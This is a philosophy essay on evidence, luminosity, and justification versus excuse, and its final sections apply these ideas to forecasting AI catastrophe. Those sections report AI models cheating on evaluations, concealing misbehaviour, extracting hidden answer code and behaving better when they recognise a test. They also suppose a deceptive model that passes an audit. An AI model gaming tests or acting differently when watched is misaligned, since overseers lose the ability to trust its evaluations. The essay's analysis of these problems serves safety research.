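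Suppose the hand is at 1, so the observer learns "4, 1 or 2". The best plan for what to believe if the hand is at 4, 1 or 2 is to give each position a confidence of 1/3, which has an expected error of 2/9 on "odd" given that condition. The observer has learned that the condition holds, so they must carry out this plan. The best plan for what to believe if they *learn* "4, 1 or 2" is to be certain that the hand is at 1. They need not carry out that plan, because they have learned only that the hand is at one of the three positions, not that they have learned this. When evidence is transparent, the two conditions are equivalent and the usual accuracy argument is unaffected.

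This defence needs only modest mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that, for a single proposition E, conditionalizing on E minimizes expected inaccuracy when one counts only worlds where E is true. The proof does not compare whole plans, so the possible bodies of evidence may overlap. In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), Richard Pettigrew returns to a similar argument that he and Hannes Leitgeb had proposed and that he had later given up. The argument's main premise is that one should maximize an expected value truncated to fit one's evidence.

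A critic can object that the plan's good score is irrelevant, because the observer has this evidence only at position 1, where the error is 4/9. Zendejas Medina can reply, as Ahmed and Salow did about the losing bet, that the observer cannot use this fact unless they can tell which evidence they have. This is a good answer about what to believe after looking, but it does not change the earlier result about free evidence.

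### Being exploited by bets

Another traditional argument for conditionalization comes from David Lewis, who argued that anyone who plans to update in any other way is open to a diachronic Dutch book. This is a series of bets, offered at different times, that together guarantee a loss even though the person finds each bet acceptable when it is offered.

Gallow concludes in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorems behind this argument also depend on the possible bodies of evidence being inconsistent with one another, and that this assumption cannot be relaxed. The game with the cups shows what can go wrong without it. Before Bonnie lifts a cup, you are 1/3 confident that the ball is under cup 2, so you will sell for 34 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if it is there. If you condition only on which cup is empty, you will become 1/2 confident and be willing to buy the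 ticket back for 49 cents, so you will lose 15 cents wherever the ball is.

In a 2018 talk to the Jowett Society, Das presented the result that a plan for updating is immune to diachronic Dutch books if and only if it is transparent and reflective. A plan is transparent, roughly, if those who comply with it are certain what their evidence is. It is reflective if it never allows inquiries guaranteed to raise one's confidence in a claim. Externalists must accept that conditionalizing can violate one or both conditions. Das takes this to cast doubt on using Dutch books to justify plans for updating.

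How much the exploitation matters depends on what the bookmaker has to know. Suppose that, in the café case, you conditionalize without slipping. Beforehand, you bet a dollar at even odds that a stranger will come in. If one does, you remain 1/2 confident that it is your friend, and the bookmaker offers you a two-dollar bet at even odds that it is. You lose a dollar overall whether your friend or a stranger comes in. But to guarantee this, the bookmaker must offer the second bet if it is a stranger and withhold it if it is your friend. You cannot tell these cases apart, so the bookmaker has to know more than you do, and losing to someone who knows more is not usually a sign of irrationality.

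That reply cannot be used for the cups, because a bookmaker who knows nothing about the ball can offer the same two trades every time. Nor can it be used for the dial, because the bookmaker can offer tickets on both "odd" and "even" and let the observer choose the losing one. Under Gallow's rule, among the occasions when the observer responds in a given way, each position comes up exactly as often as the rule would lead them to expect. No series of bets on the hand's position can therefore guarantee that an observer who follows the rule will lose, unless the bookmaker knows something about the position that the observer's response does not reveal.

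## Justification and excuse when norms are not luminous

An observer of the dial who tries to follow the evidence may respond to the wrong position without being able to tell. Rules about how to act raise the same problem. Williamson gives the example of Hamlet, who is considering an action that is rational for him if and only if he knows a certain claim p. Hamlet understands this condition and knows p. But it is almost certain on his evidence that he does not know p, and so almost certain that the action is not rational.

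### Hamlet's predicament

The dial with sixty positions and a margin of 5 is such a case. Suppose the hand is at 20, and Hamlet can take a bet that wins $1 if it is between 15 and 25 and loses $20 otherwise. He knows that it is between 15 and 25, so the bet is worth taking. If the hand were at 19, however, his evidence would leave open positions 14 to 24, and the expected value of the bet would be (10 − 20)/11, or about −91 cents. It would be at least as bad at every other position he cannot rule out, other than 20. So the probability on his evidence that taking the bet is rational is only 1/11. His best estimate of the bet's expected value on his evidence is about −$4.21, although his evidence guarantees a win.

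Williamson rejects the view that Hamlet should decline, because in the case as described, the action is rational if Hamlet knows p, and he does know it. One could deny that he knows p, but the same reasoning would rule out most of what people know through imperfect senses. The same problem arises if the action's rationality depends on what Hamlet rationally believes instead of what he knows.

Williamson concludes that Hamlet should act, and that if he doesn't, he has "a good excuse—not justification". Someone with a justification has kept the relevant norm, while someone with only an excuse has broken it but is not to blame. For example, a driver who carefully reverses out of a drive and runs over a neighbour's dog may have an excuse for killing it, but has no justification.

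### Norms that one can break without being able to tell

Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, generalises the problem. A norm states that one ought to do something, or may do it, if and only if some condition holds. She calls a norm lucid if competent people who know it are always in a position to know whether each action open to them would comply with it. If there is no condition whose presence or absence one can always detect, no norm is lucid.

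Philosophers usually raise this difficulty for norms about the outside world, such as the consequentialist norm that one should do whatever will have the best results. Frank Jackson objects that a guide to action must be "a story from the inside", so many philosophers prefer to say that one should do what one believes will be best, or what is probably best. But Srinivasan points out that one cannot always tell what one believes, or what is probable on one's evidence, either. The difficulty also arises for any decision procedure one might adopt to avoid it.

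The four-position dial shows that such a retreat can achieve little. Suppose the first rule is to match one's confidence in "odd" to the evidence. An observer who cannot tell what this requires might adopt a second rule, which is to have whatever confidence the first rule most probably requires. A third rule could then be to have whatever confidence the second most probably requires.

| Real position | First rule | Second rule | Third rule |
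|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 or 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When the hand is at 1, the possible positions are 4, 1 and 2. The first rule requires a confidence of 2/3 at positions 4 and 2, so the second rule requires 2/3 at position 1. But the second rule requires 1/3 at positions 4 and 2, so the observer is no better able to tell what it requires than what the first rule requires. The third rule is identical to the first.

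One of the two reasons Srinivasan distinguishes for wanting lucid norms is that norms should guide people, but ordinary guidance does not require lucidity. At Passover, for example, one can follow the norm of setting a place for every guest and one extra, even though a guest may fail to turn up or someone may arrive unexpectedly. Lucidity may not complete the guidance anyway. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, suggests that knowing what one ought to do may not even be necessary for settling what to do, since deliberation ends in an intention.

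The other reason is that people should be able to avoid blame by avoiding wrongdoing, so that anyone who breaks a norm is at fault. Without lucid norms this is impossible, because however carefully we choose a norm, some people will break it through bad luck.

A defender of inward-looking norms might settle for a norm if people can nearly always tell whether they are following it. This would be reasonable if people knew their own minds much better than their surroundings. But Srinivasan cites Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues from psychological research that people are systematically worse at judging their emotions and mental imagery than at judging the outside world.

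### Three layers of norms

If people can break any norm blamelessly, we need an account of what makes them blameless. Williamson gives one in *Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios*. He starts with a primary norm, such as "keep your promises", and derives two others from it. The secondary norm is to be disposed to comply with the primary norm. The tertiary norm is to do what someone with that disposition would do in one's situation.

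Suppose you promise to meet a friend at noon, and a prankster sends you a convincing message that moves the meeting to one o'clock. You come at one and break your promise, which violates the primary norm. But you satisfy the secondary norm because you are disposed to keep your promises, and the tertiary norm because anyone so disposed would also have come at one. On Williamson's view, justification requires complying with the primary norm, while complying with only the tertiary norm provides an excuse.

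Williamson's primary norm for belief is to believe only what one knows. A brain in a vat that receives the experiences of an ordinary life and believes that it has hands breaks this norm, because it does not know that it has hands. But it has an excuse, because it has the same dispositions as an ordinary person and believes what an ordinary person with those experiences would believe.

Hamlet has an excuse of the same kind if he declines the bet. Even if people with his eyesight were disposed to bet only when they knew they would win, they would sometimes mistake position 20 for 18 and decline. An observer of the four-position dial who responds at position 1 as if the hand were at 2 also does what someone disposed to follow the evidence would often do. The tertiary norm is not lucid either, because one cannot always tell what a person with good dispositions would do.

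Williamson argues that satisfying the tertiary norm merely excuses a belief and does not justify it. His argument relies on examples of beliefs that seem unjustified even though they satisfy the norm as he states it. Dykstra replies in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* that Williamson's statement of the norm is too rough, and that the beliefs in his examples do not satisfy a more careful version. If Dykstra is right, Williamson needs another argument.

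Complying with the primary norm may also not be enough for justification, since someone might keep a promise only by accident. *Justification, conformity, and the norm of belief* (2020) argues that a justified belief must conform to the norm for reasons that are sufficient and undefeated.

In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, the legal theorist Edwards (2025) considers a related condition on actions: a person has a justification for an act only if they have an undefeated reason for it and would have had an excuse without that reason. The friend who came at one o'clock has only an excuse. It is doubtful whether Hamlet would be justified in taking the bet, because if the hand turned out to be at 26, he would have little excuse, since he could have known that taking the bet was probably irrational. On this account, an act that Williamson considers rational may lack a justification.

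### Whether the deceived person is merely excused

Many philosophers think a brain in a vat can have justified beliefs. Stewart Cohen made the case influential in 1984, and Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, quotes his view that it is "clearly false" to deny that such a subject's beliefs could be justified. He argues that justification is normative and that nobody is responsible for circumstances they cannot know about. Cohen and Comesaña defend people in Gettier cases on similar grounds.

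The way excuses work provides a good argument for this position. Williamson compares the deceived person to a careful surgeon whose patient dies because a resentful technician has switched the labels on two bottles. The surgeon has an excuse partly because it was sensible to trust the labels. A surgeon who chose a bottle by horoscope would have no excuse. So the excuse seems to depend on a prior fact about which beliefs are reasonable, and internalists can say that this fact is what they mean by "justified".

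Littlejohn, in *A justification for excuses*, defends the rival view that only knowledge is justified. He accepts the link with reasonableness but makes it part of the excuse. On his view, being reasonable explains why certain people escape blame but does not show that they kept the norm. This answers the argument about the surgeon, because a good excuse can depend on reasonable belief without becoming a justification.

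An excuse may not explain everything we want to say in the deceived person's favour. Joshua Schechter argues that someone with strong grounds for a false claim sometimes ought to assert it, and would not merely be blameless for doing so. For example, if a nurse has strong but misleading evidence that a medicine is poisoned, she should warn the patient, and we would criticise her if she kept quiet. An externalist can explain this case by what she does know, which is that there are strong signs of poison and that silence would be risky. This explanation is harder to extend to a brain in a vat, which knows much less about its situation, although it may still know how things appear.

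Smithies can treat the deceived person and the ordinary person alike, because on his view both have the same evidence. But he also needs something like an excuse for people who cannot meet his ideal. The woman who fails to notice the last moment at which she feels cold falls short of it, and it would be harsh to blame her.

### Justification as ignorance

Sven Rosenkranz proposes an account that gives internalists more of what they want. On his view, one has justification for p if and only if one is not in a position to know that one is not in a position to know p. The brain in the vat is not in a position to know that it has hands. But it is also not in a position to know this about itself, so it has justification for believing that it has hands.

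In Williamson's clock model with apparent positions, this account agrees with the internalist. If the hand appears to be at 20, the observer can never rule out that it really is there. If it were, they would know that it is between 15 and 25. They therefore have justification for that claim wherever the hand is, even at 28. Because the model assumes that they know the apparent position, they can always tell that they have this justification.

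Without that assumption, justification is not luminous. In the simple model, an observer has justification for the same claim when the hand is at 25, because they cannot rule out 20. But they cannot rule out 30 either, and if the hand were at 30, they would know it was not at 20 and would lack the justification.

Rosenkranz gives a general argument that justification can resist the anti-luminosity argument. In Smith's example from *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?*, you have left your car in a car park when a car like yours approaches in the distance. At first you have justification to believe that your car is where you left it. By the time the approaching car passes, you can see that it is either yours or a near-perfect copy, so you know that you are not in a position to know where your car is.

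The usual argument assumes that you could easily still believe that you have justification just after you have lost it. Rosenkranz argues that this is impossible for someone who has done everything they can to settle the matter. Once they had lost justification, they would know that they were in no position to know where the car was, and they could not know this while believing that they were in no position to know it.

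Smith accepts that this reasoning defeats the usual argument but doubts that it shows justification is luminous. The same reasoning would also defeat the usual argument when applied to the condition of not being in a position to know p, and Rosenkranz himself agrees that people can be in that condition without being able to tell.

Smith also offers a new argument, about beliefs that end too early rather than too late. It assumes that if you lack a belief at one moment, you could easily have lacked it a moment earlier. A moment after you last have justification, you either still believe that you have it or you do not. If you do not, there is a very similar case in which you already lack the belief at the last moment of justification. In that case you have justification but do not know that you do, although you have done everything you can to find out. If you do still believe it, your belief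 is now false, so you did not know at the last moment that you had justification.

Smith notes that one might block the new argument with further assumptions about being in a position to know, but these assumptions are more controversial than the ones Rosenkranz started with. Rosenkranz's account may therefore guarantee that careful people never wrongly believe they have justification, but not that they can always tell when they have it.

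### Justified without being able to say why

Srinivasan argues that intuitions about examples do not favour internalism as clearly as philosophers have supposed. In her first case, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend. The friend's father is polite and generous, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist. She can't point to anything he did. In fact he is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up subtle cues in his behaviour. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified, although she has no idea that she is sensitive to such cues.

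Srinivasan compares Nour with Laurence BonJour's Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who finds himself believing, without evidence, that the President is in New York. Most people think Norman's belief is unjustified. Yet he and Nour are both reliably sensitive to the truth and unaware that they are.

An internalist might reply that Nour's evidence is what she saw and heard. Srinivasan stipulates that Nour detects the cues unconsciously, but she also considers a version in which Nour experiences them. Suppose another guest has the same experiences, but her host is merely awkward. Srinivasan thinks this guest's belief would not be justified, so the experiences cannot be what justifies Nour's. Those who already think justification depends on experience are unlikely to share this intuition.

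Srinivasan also describes Radha, whose husband beats her and tells her that she deserves it. Everyone she knows agrees, and so does she after careful reflection. Srinivasan judges that Radha has an excuse for her belief but no justification, because a patriarchal ideology has cut her off from the moral facts. Radha resembles the brain in the vat, whose beliefs internalists regard as justified.

Some internalists hold that anyone can discover by reflection that such beatings are wrong, so Radha must have reflected badly. Srinivasan finds this implausible, and it also makes Radha more responsible for her error than she seems to be. Another reply is that political sympathy distorts our judgement of these cases. Srinivasan answers by imagining a world where abortion is wrong. Everyone around Thomas denies this, but he has a reliable sense that it is wrong. She thinks his belief is justified,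 although her own politics incline her the other way.

These comparisons show that internalists cannot simply count the traditional examples in their favour. They do not refute internalism, because one can argue from either case in a pair to the other. Someone sure that Norman is unjustified, for example, can conclude that Nour is too. Nour's case also need not be a counterexample to the KK principle. Srinivasan notes that, on Stalnaker's account, Nour may know that she knows even though she cannot explain how.

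### Correct beliefs from bad dispositions

Srinivasan's remaining case is about Charles, a working-class fellow of an Oxford college who correctly concludes that he has experienced classism there. The Master, whom he has good reason to trust, assures him that he is being oversensitive. Charles dismisses this, and Srinivasan thinks he still knows that he has experienced classism. But she allows that he may be somewhat dogmatic. If the college had been fair and the Master right, he would have gone on falsely believing that he had experienced classism.

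Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who defends level-splitting, argues that a person can know something and still be unreasonable in believing it. In one of her examples, which Srinivasan adapts, a gallery visitor sees a red sculpture, and an assistant tells her falsely that a hidden red light is making it look red. The visitor ignores this and keeps believing that the sculpture is red. Lasonen-Aarnio holds that she still knows this, but unreasonably. Her belief is correct, but it comes from a bad disposition, because people who ignore false warnings like this one will also ignore true ones.

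Conversely, the brain in the vat forms false beliefs through dispositions that would give an ordinary person knowledge. Lasonen-Aarnio can therefore praise it without saying that its beliefs are correct, and criticise the gallery visitor without denying her knowledge. This is clearer than using a single word for both evaluations. But neither standard is luminous, because people can be as wrong about the dispositions behind their beliefs as about anything else. For example, Charles may be unable to tell whether he is responding to classism or merely being stubborn.

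### How much depends on the word "justified"

All sides can agree that the brain in the vat does not know that it has hands, but is blameless and reasons well. Srinivasan observes that many externalists have their own term for this good standing. Alvin Goldman calls it weak justification, Ralph Wedgwood calls it rationality, and Lasonen-Aarnio calls it reasonableness. If an internalist who calls the brain "justified" means only that it has this standing, the dispute over the brain in the vat is largely verbal.

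Srinivasan thinks a real disagreement remains, because these externalists say knowledge requires the external kind of justification. The disagreement affects whether Nour and Charles count as knowing. If knowledge requires grounds one is aware of, Nour does not know that her host is racist. If misleading testimony always destroys knowledge, Charles stops knowing about the classism when the Master reassures him. Both conclusions are substantive, unless one also allows several kinds of knowledge.

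Philosophers also disagree about whether a justified belief justifies acting on it. Williamson imagines a consistent Nazi who has a strong intuition that he should kill certain people, and asks why, if his belief is justified, he would not be justified in acting on it. Paul Boghossian replies that nothing automatically follows about what the Nazi has reason to do. Srinivasan reports that Williamson responds with the case of a brain in a vat that believes it ought to save a drowning child. Internalists will want to say that the brain is justified in trying. If they deny that the Nazi's justified belief justifies his action, they have to explain why the brain's belief justifies its attempt. They also weaken one of their main reasons for internalism, which is that justification should guide what we do.

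The dispute about evidence is not verbal either. Suppose someone looks at a red wall in normal light, and a ticket that pays a dollar if the wall is red costs 95 cents. They should buy the ticket if their evidence includes the wall's colour, but not if it includes only that the wall looks red, which makes it 0.9 probable that the wall is red.

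## Why the evidential probability of AI catastrophe is hard to know

The dispute over whether a person's evidence includes the colour of a wall, or only how the wall looks, also matters to people who forecast whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. They rely heavily on tests of AI models, and a test can fail without anyone noticing. From here on, an AI catastrophe is an event before 2100 in which AI systems, acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, kill at least a tenth of humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. This excludes disasters caused by people using AI as a weapon. The date and the threshold are arbitrary, but a forecast would be unclear without them.

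### Three kinds of uncertainty

Forecasters may be unsure whether a catastrophe will happen, and they express this uncertainty as a probability, such as 5 or 20 per cent. They may also be unsure what their evidence is, such as whether it includes the fact that a model does not deceive people or only the fact that a test found no deception. Even if they know what their evidence is, they may be unsure how likely it makes a catastrophe.

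This last difficulty is common in practice. In June, the research organisation METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR considered this partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to evade detection. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reasons similarly about a later OpenAI model. It scored about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He expects such tests to become more misleading, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. People who accept the same test result can therefore disagree about whether it is good news.

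The perfect reasoner in Williamson's models doesn't have this problem, but may still be unable to tell what their evidence is. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone whether a test measured what its designers intended, because that depends on what happened in a laboratory. A perfect reasoner can therefore be rationally unsure how probable catastrophe is on their evidence.

### A measurement with three results

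METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

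A forecaster who reads these results knows exactly which numbers METR reported, but knows the model's abilities only roughly. They can surely know that its horizon is longer than a minute, but they do not know that it is 11.3 hours. The strongest lower bound they know is somewhere between the two, and they may be unable to say exactly where. The observer of the unmarked clock is in the same position. The confidence intervals do not remove this difficulty, because each assumes one scoring rule, and the estimates vary more between scoring rules than they do under METR's usual one.

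METR's own conclusion was less precise and relied on other evidence. METR inferred from benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and from the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This matters for the probability of catastrophe because METR thinks current models pose a low risk of catastrophic loss of control, and attributes this more to their limited capability than to their alignment.

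### Evidence that people only thought they had

In other cases, people thought they had evidence that they lacked. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks from real software projects, with hidden tests that a model's solution must pass. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), a post explaining why the company had abandoned that older benchmark. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation, estimating that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. An automated review had identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers had identified 249. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct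 solutions, while others let incomplete solutions pass.

Before July, someone who read that a model had failed one of these tasks might have concluded that it could not write the software. If the task was broken and the model's solution was correct, that conclusion was false, so under E = K it was never part of their evidence. They knew only that the model had failed the hidden tests. Like the visitor looking at the painted mule, they could not tell that they lacked the stronger evidence. Even a correct conclusion from a sound task may not have been knowledge, because so many other tasks were broken, as when someone sees a real barn among fakes.

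FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had similar faults. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, warned on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, which addressed errors in 42 per cent. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores then rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore made little difference to people comparing models, but anyone who had used the old scores to judge how much mathematics the models could do had underestimated it.

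These benchmarks measure ability, which is only indirectly related to catastrophe. But OpenAI uses such results in decisions about safety and deployment, and warns that flawed evaluations can distort the case for a model's safety.

### Tests that a model recognises

Safety tests can also fail because the model recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post from November, describes a recent example in a model made by the AI company Anthropic. On a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time overall and almost never on most tasks. The next most honest model cheated about three times as often. The result was so good that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem.

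But peralice also took a task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 may therefore have cheated so rarely on the other tasks only because it recognised them as tests. The post calls these findings very tentative, and peralice tried the added line on only one task, so the findings are a reason to distrust the benchmark but don't show how misleading it was.

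Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. The Spanish-language news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) says the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether models respect warnings. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

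Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, whereas telling them its purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. The tests and real situations were only approximately matched. Still, forecasters who suspect that a model recognised a test should not assume they know which way this affected the result.

Developers cannot always tell from a model's written reasoning whether it has recognised a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions an Anthropic model, Mythos, that behaved as if it had recognised a test but left no trace of this in its reasoning. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A test that worked on one model may also fail on the next.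 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that test environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Outsiders can check the tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to assess how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, among other things. Such a review can give forecasters better evidence, but it can also miss a problem without anyone noticing.

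### An invented audit

An example with invented numbers shows how a failed test affects the probability of catastrophe. A forecaster reads that an audit of an AI model found no deception. Either the audit is sound and the model does not deceive people, or the model deceives people but recognised the audit and behaved honestly during it. Given that the audit reported no deception, the prior probability that it is sound is 0.8. Catastrophe has a probability of 0.05 if the audit is sound and 0.25 if it is not.

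If the audit is sound, the forecaster knows its finding, that the model does not deceive people. This rules out the other possibility, so the evidential probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If the audit is unsound, they know only that it reported no deception. Both possibilities remain open, and the evidential probability is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09.

In that case the forecaster cannot tell that the probability is 9 per cent, because for all they know the audit is sound and the probability is 5 per cent. Their best estimate of the evidential probability is

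0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.058.

| | Audit sound | Audit unsound |
|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster knows | The model does not deceive people | The audit reported no deception |
| Evidential probability of catastrophe | 5% | 9% |
| Best estimate of that probability | 5% | 5.8% |

The example has the same structure as the red wall, so positive access holds and negative access fails. If the audit is unsound, the probability of catastrophe on the forecaster's evidence is 9 per cent, but it is 80 per cent probable on that same evidence that the figure is 5 per cent. Both figures are well below the 25 per cent that the forecaster would reach if they learned that the audit was unsound.

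More generally, let s be the probability that the audit is sound, and let a and b be the probabilities of catastrophe if it is sound and if it is unsound, respectively. When the audit is unsound, the evidential probability exceeds the forecaster's best estimate of it by s(1 − s)(b − a). In this example, the gap is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. For given values of a and b, the gap is largest when the audit is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

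Suppose a second, independent audit is added, each audit has a 0.8 chance of being sound, and forecasters know the findings of the sound ones. Their possible bodies of evidence then overlap, as in the case of the two paintings. When exactly one audit is sound, their evidence makes it 80 per cent probable that both are. But the prior probability that both are sound, given that at least one is, is only 0.64/0.96, or about 67 per cent. This violates Trust, and for some bets on whether both audits are sound, a forecaster would expect to do better without the audits.

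### Counting only the report

A cautious forecaster might count as evidence only the fact that the audit reported its finding, not the finding itself. They would have this evidence whether or not the audit was sound. Both access principles would then hold, the evidential probability of catastrophe would be 9 per cent in either case, and a perfect reasoner could know this. Someone who had treated SWE-bench Pro this way would not have drawn the conclusions about what models can do that were withdrawn in July.

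The objection is strong in this example. If there is a one-in-five chance that the audit failed, the forecaster probably doesn't know the audit's finding even when the audit is sound, because they could so easily have been wrong. Salow's elusive externalism also implies that anyone who takes the possibility of failure seriously should use "my evidence" in the strict sense, which includes only the report.

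An externalist can answer by supposing that the audit is more reliable. If it has a 0.99 chance of being sound, denying that readers can know what it found would also cast doubt on much of what people learn from others. But the gap between the evidential probability and the forecaster's best estimate of it then shrinks from 3.2 percentage points to about 0.2. So for a single audit, the more plausible it is that the forecaster can know its finding, the less it matters that they cannot always tell whether they know it. Small failures may still add up for someone who relies on many sources, like Salow's creature with its 10,000 ways of learning facts.

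Forecasters who cautiously count only the report as evidence still have to decide how strongly it supports the claim that the model is honest, which depends on how likely such audits are to be sound. If they lowered that probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 9 to 13 per cent. Real forecasters may find the soundness of audits no easier to judge than whether they know the audit's finding. It is also unclear how much evidence caution should exclude, since forecasters can misread or misremember a report. Williamson would add that they are not always in a position to know even how things seem to them.

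### Unknown or indeterminate

Another objection is that there may be no fact about what the evidential probability of catastrophe is. The calculations assume a single correct prior. The symmetry of a dial's positions makes it natural to weight them equally, but the possible futures of AI have no such symmetry. Reasonable people could start with different priors, and perhaps nothing determines which is correct.

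Suppose one acceptable prior makes catastrophe 2 per cent probable if the audit is sound and 15 per cent probable if it is not, while another makes it 8 and 35 per cent probable. Acceptable priors fill the range in between, and all of them give the audit a 0.8 chance of being sound. If the audit is sound, the evidential probability of catastrophe is between 2 and 8 per cent, and no number in that range is uniquely correct. If it is unsound, the range is 4.6 to 13.4 per cent. The forecaster still cannot tell which range applies, because they cannot tell whether they know the audit's finding. So even if the objection is right about priors, the forecaster is still uncertain about what their evidence is.

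It does change what forecasters can learn from one another. In Dorst's spoons example, Disa's opinion matters because it is evidence about what the shared evidence supports. If two forecasters share all their evidence and their numbers fall within the range it permits, the difference between their numbers need not mean that either forecaster is mistaken. But if only one of them knows that the audit failed, that knowledge may explain the difference.

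The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol involve both ignorance and indeterminacy. Whether the model could have solved a task without cheating is a question of fact, even if METR could not answer it. Whether a solution that exploits a flaw in the test should count as a success is partly a decision about what to measure, and more data about the model would not settle it.

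## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe should report

Suppose someone asks the forecaster in the audit example how likely an AI catastrophe is. The audit was unsound, but the forecaster has only read its report and cannot tell. They could try to state any of four things.

| Kind of report | What it would be if the audit is unsound |
|---|---|
| The probability that the evidence supports | 9% |
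| The best estimate of that probability | 5.8% |
| A distribution over that probability | 80% that it is 5%, 20% that it is 9% |
| A conditional report | 5% if the audit is sound, 25% if it is not, and 80% confidence that it is sound |

A reader who knows that the audit failed should be 25 per cent confident of catastrophe, and only the conditional report contains that figure. The reader cannot work it out from 9 per cent alone, because 9 per cent would also result from probabilities of 7 per cent if the audit is sound and 17 per cent if it is not. The same is true of 5.8 per cent, which is also compatible with different pairs of probabilities.

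The distribution is likely to mislead this reader, even though it looks more informative. On learning that the audit failed, they would naturally choose 9 per cent, which is what the evidence supports for someone who does *not* know that it failed. A reader who knew how the example works could calculate the 25 per cent, but the distribution doesn't show that an audit is involved. Another forecaster might give the same distribution because they are unsure how much weight a familiar argument deserves. If they learned that 9 per cent was the right response to the argument, they would adopt 9 per cent.

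The conditional report also helps a reader who trusts audits less than the forecaster does. Someone who thinks half of such audits fail can replace the 80 per cent with 50 and get 15 per cent.

The conditional report is also the only one of the four that the forecaster can be sure of getting right. The first three depend on what the forecaster's evidence is, and if the audit is sound they all reduce to 5 per cent. The conditional report is the same whether or not the audit is sound, because its 80 per cent is the probability that the audit is sound given only what it reported. If evidence is knowledge and the audit is sound, this understates the forecaster's evidence, since they know what the audit found. A conditional report therefore omits some information, but the forecaster can identify the figures it requires.

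A conditional probability helps only readers whose extra information is about the condition. Someone who has learned of a new treaty on AI development would need probabilities with and without the treaty. Forecasters can't give probabilities for every condition, so they have to judge which uncertainties matter most to their readers.

### Scoring the answers

If the forecaster must give a single number, we can compare policies by their expected squared error, calculated before anyone knows whether the audit is sound. The first row shows what someone who could check the audit would achieve.

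| Policy | Answer if sound | Answer if unsound | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the audit | 5% | 25% | 0.0755 |
| Follow the evidence | 5% | 9% | 0.0806 |
| Always say 9% | 9% | 9% | 0.0819 |
| Give the best estimate | 5% | 5.8% | 0.0829 |
| Always say 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.0835 |

For example, someone who follows the evidence says 5 per cent if the audit is sound, with an expected error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the audit is unsound, they say 9 per cent, with an expected error of 0.25 × 0.91² + 0.75 × 0.09² = 0.2131. The average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.0806.

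Following the evidence is the best policy for a forecaster who can't check the audit, but nobody can knowingly follow it. If the forecaster could tell that the policy required reporting 9 per cent, they would infer that the audit had failed and report 25 per cent instead.

A forecaster who tries to follow the evidence will therefore sometimes say 5 per cent after an unsound audit. Williamson could say they have an excuse, but the answer is still less accurate. If they make this mistake after more than four in nine unsound audits, they would do better by always saying 9 per cent, even if they never make the opposite mistake.

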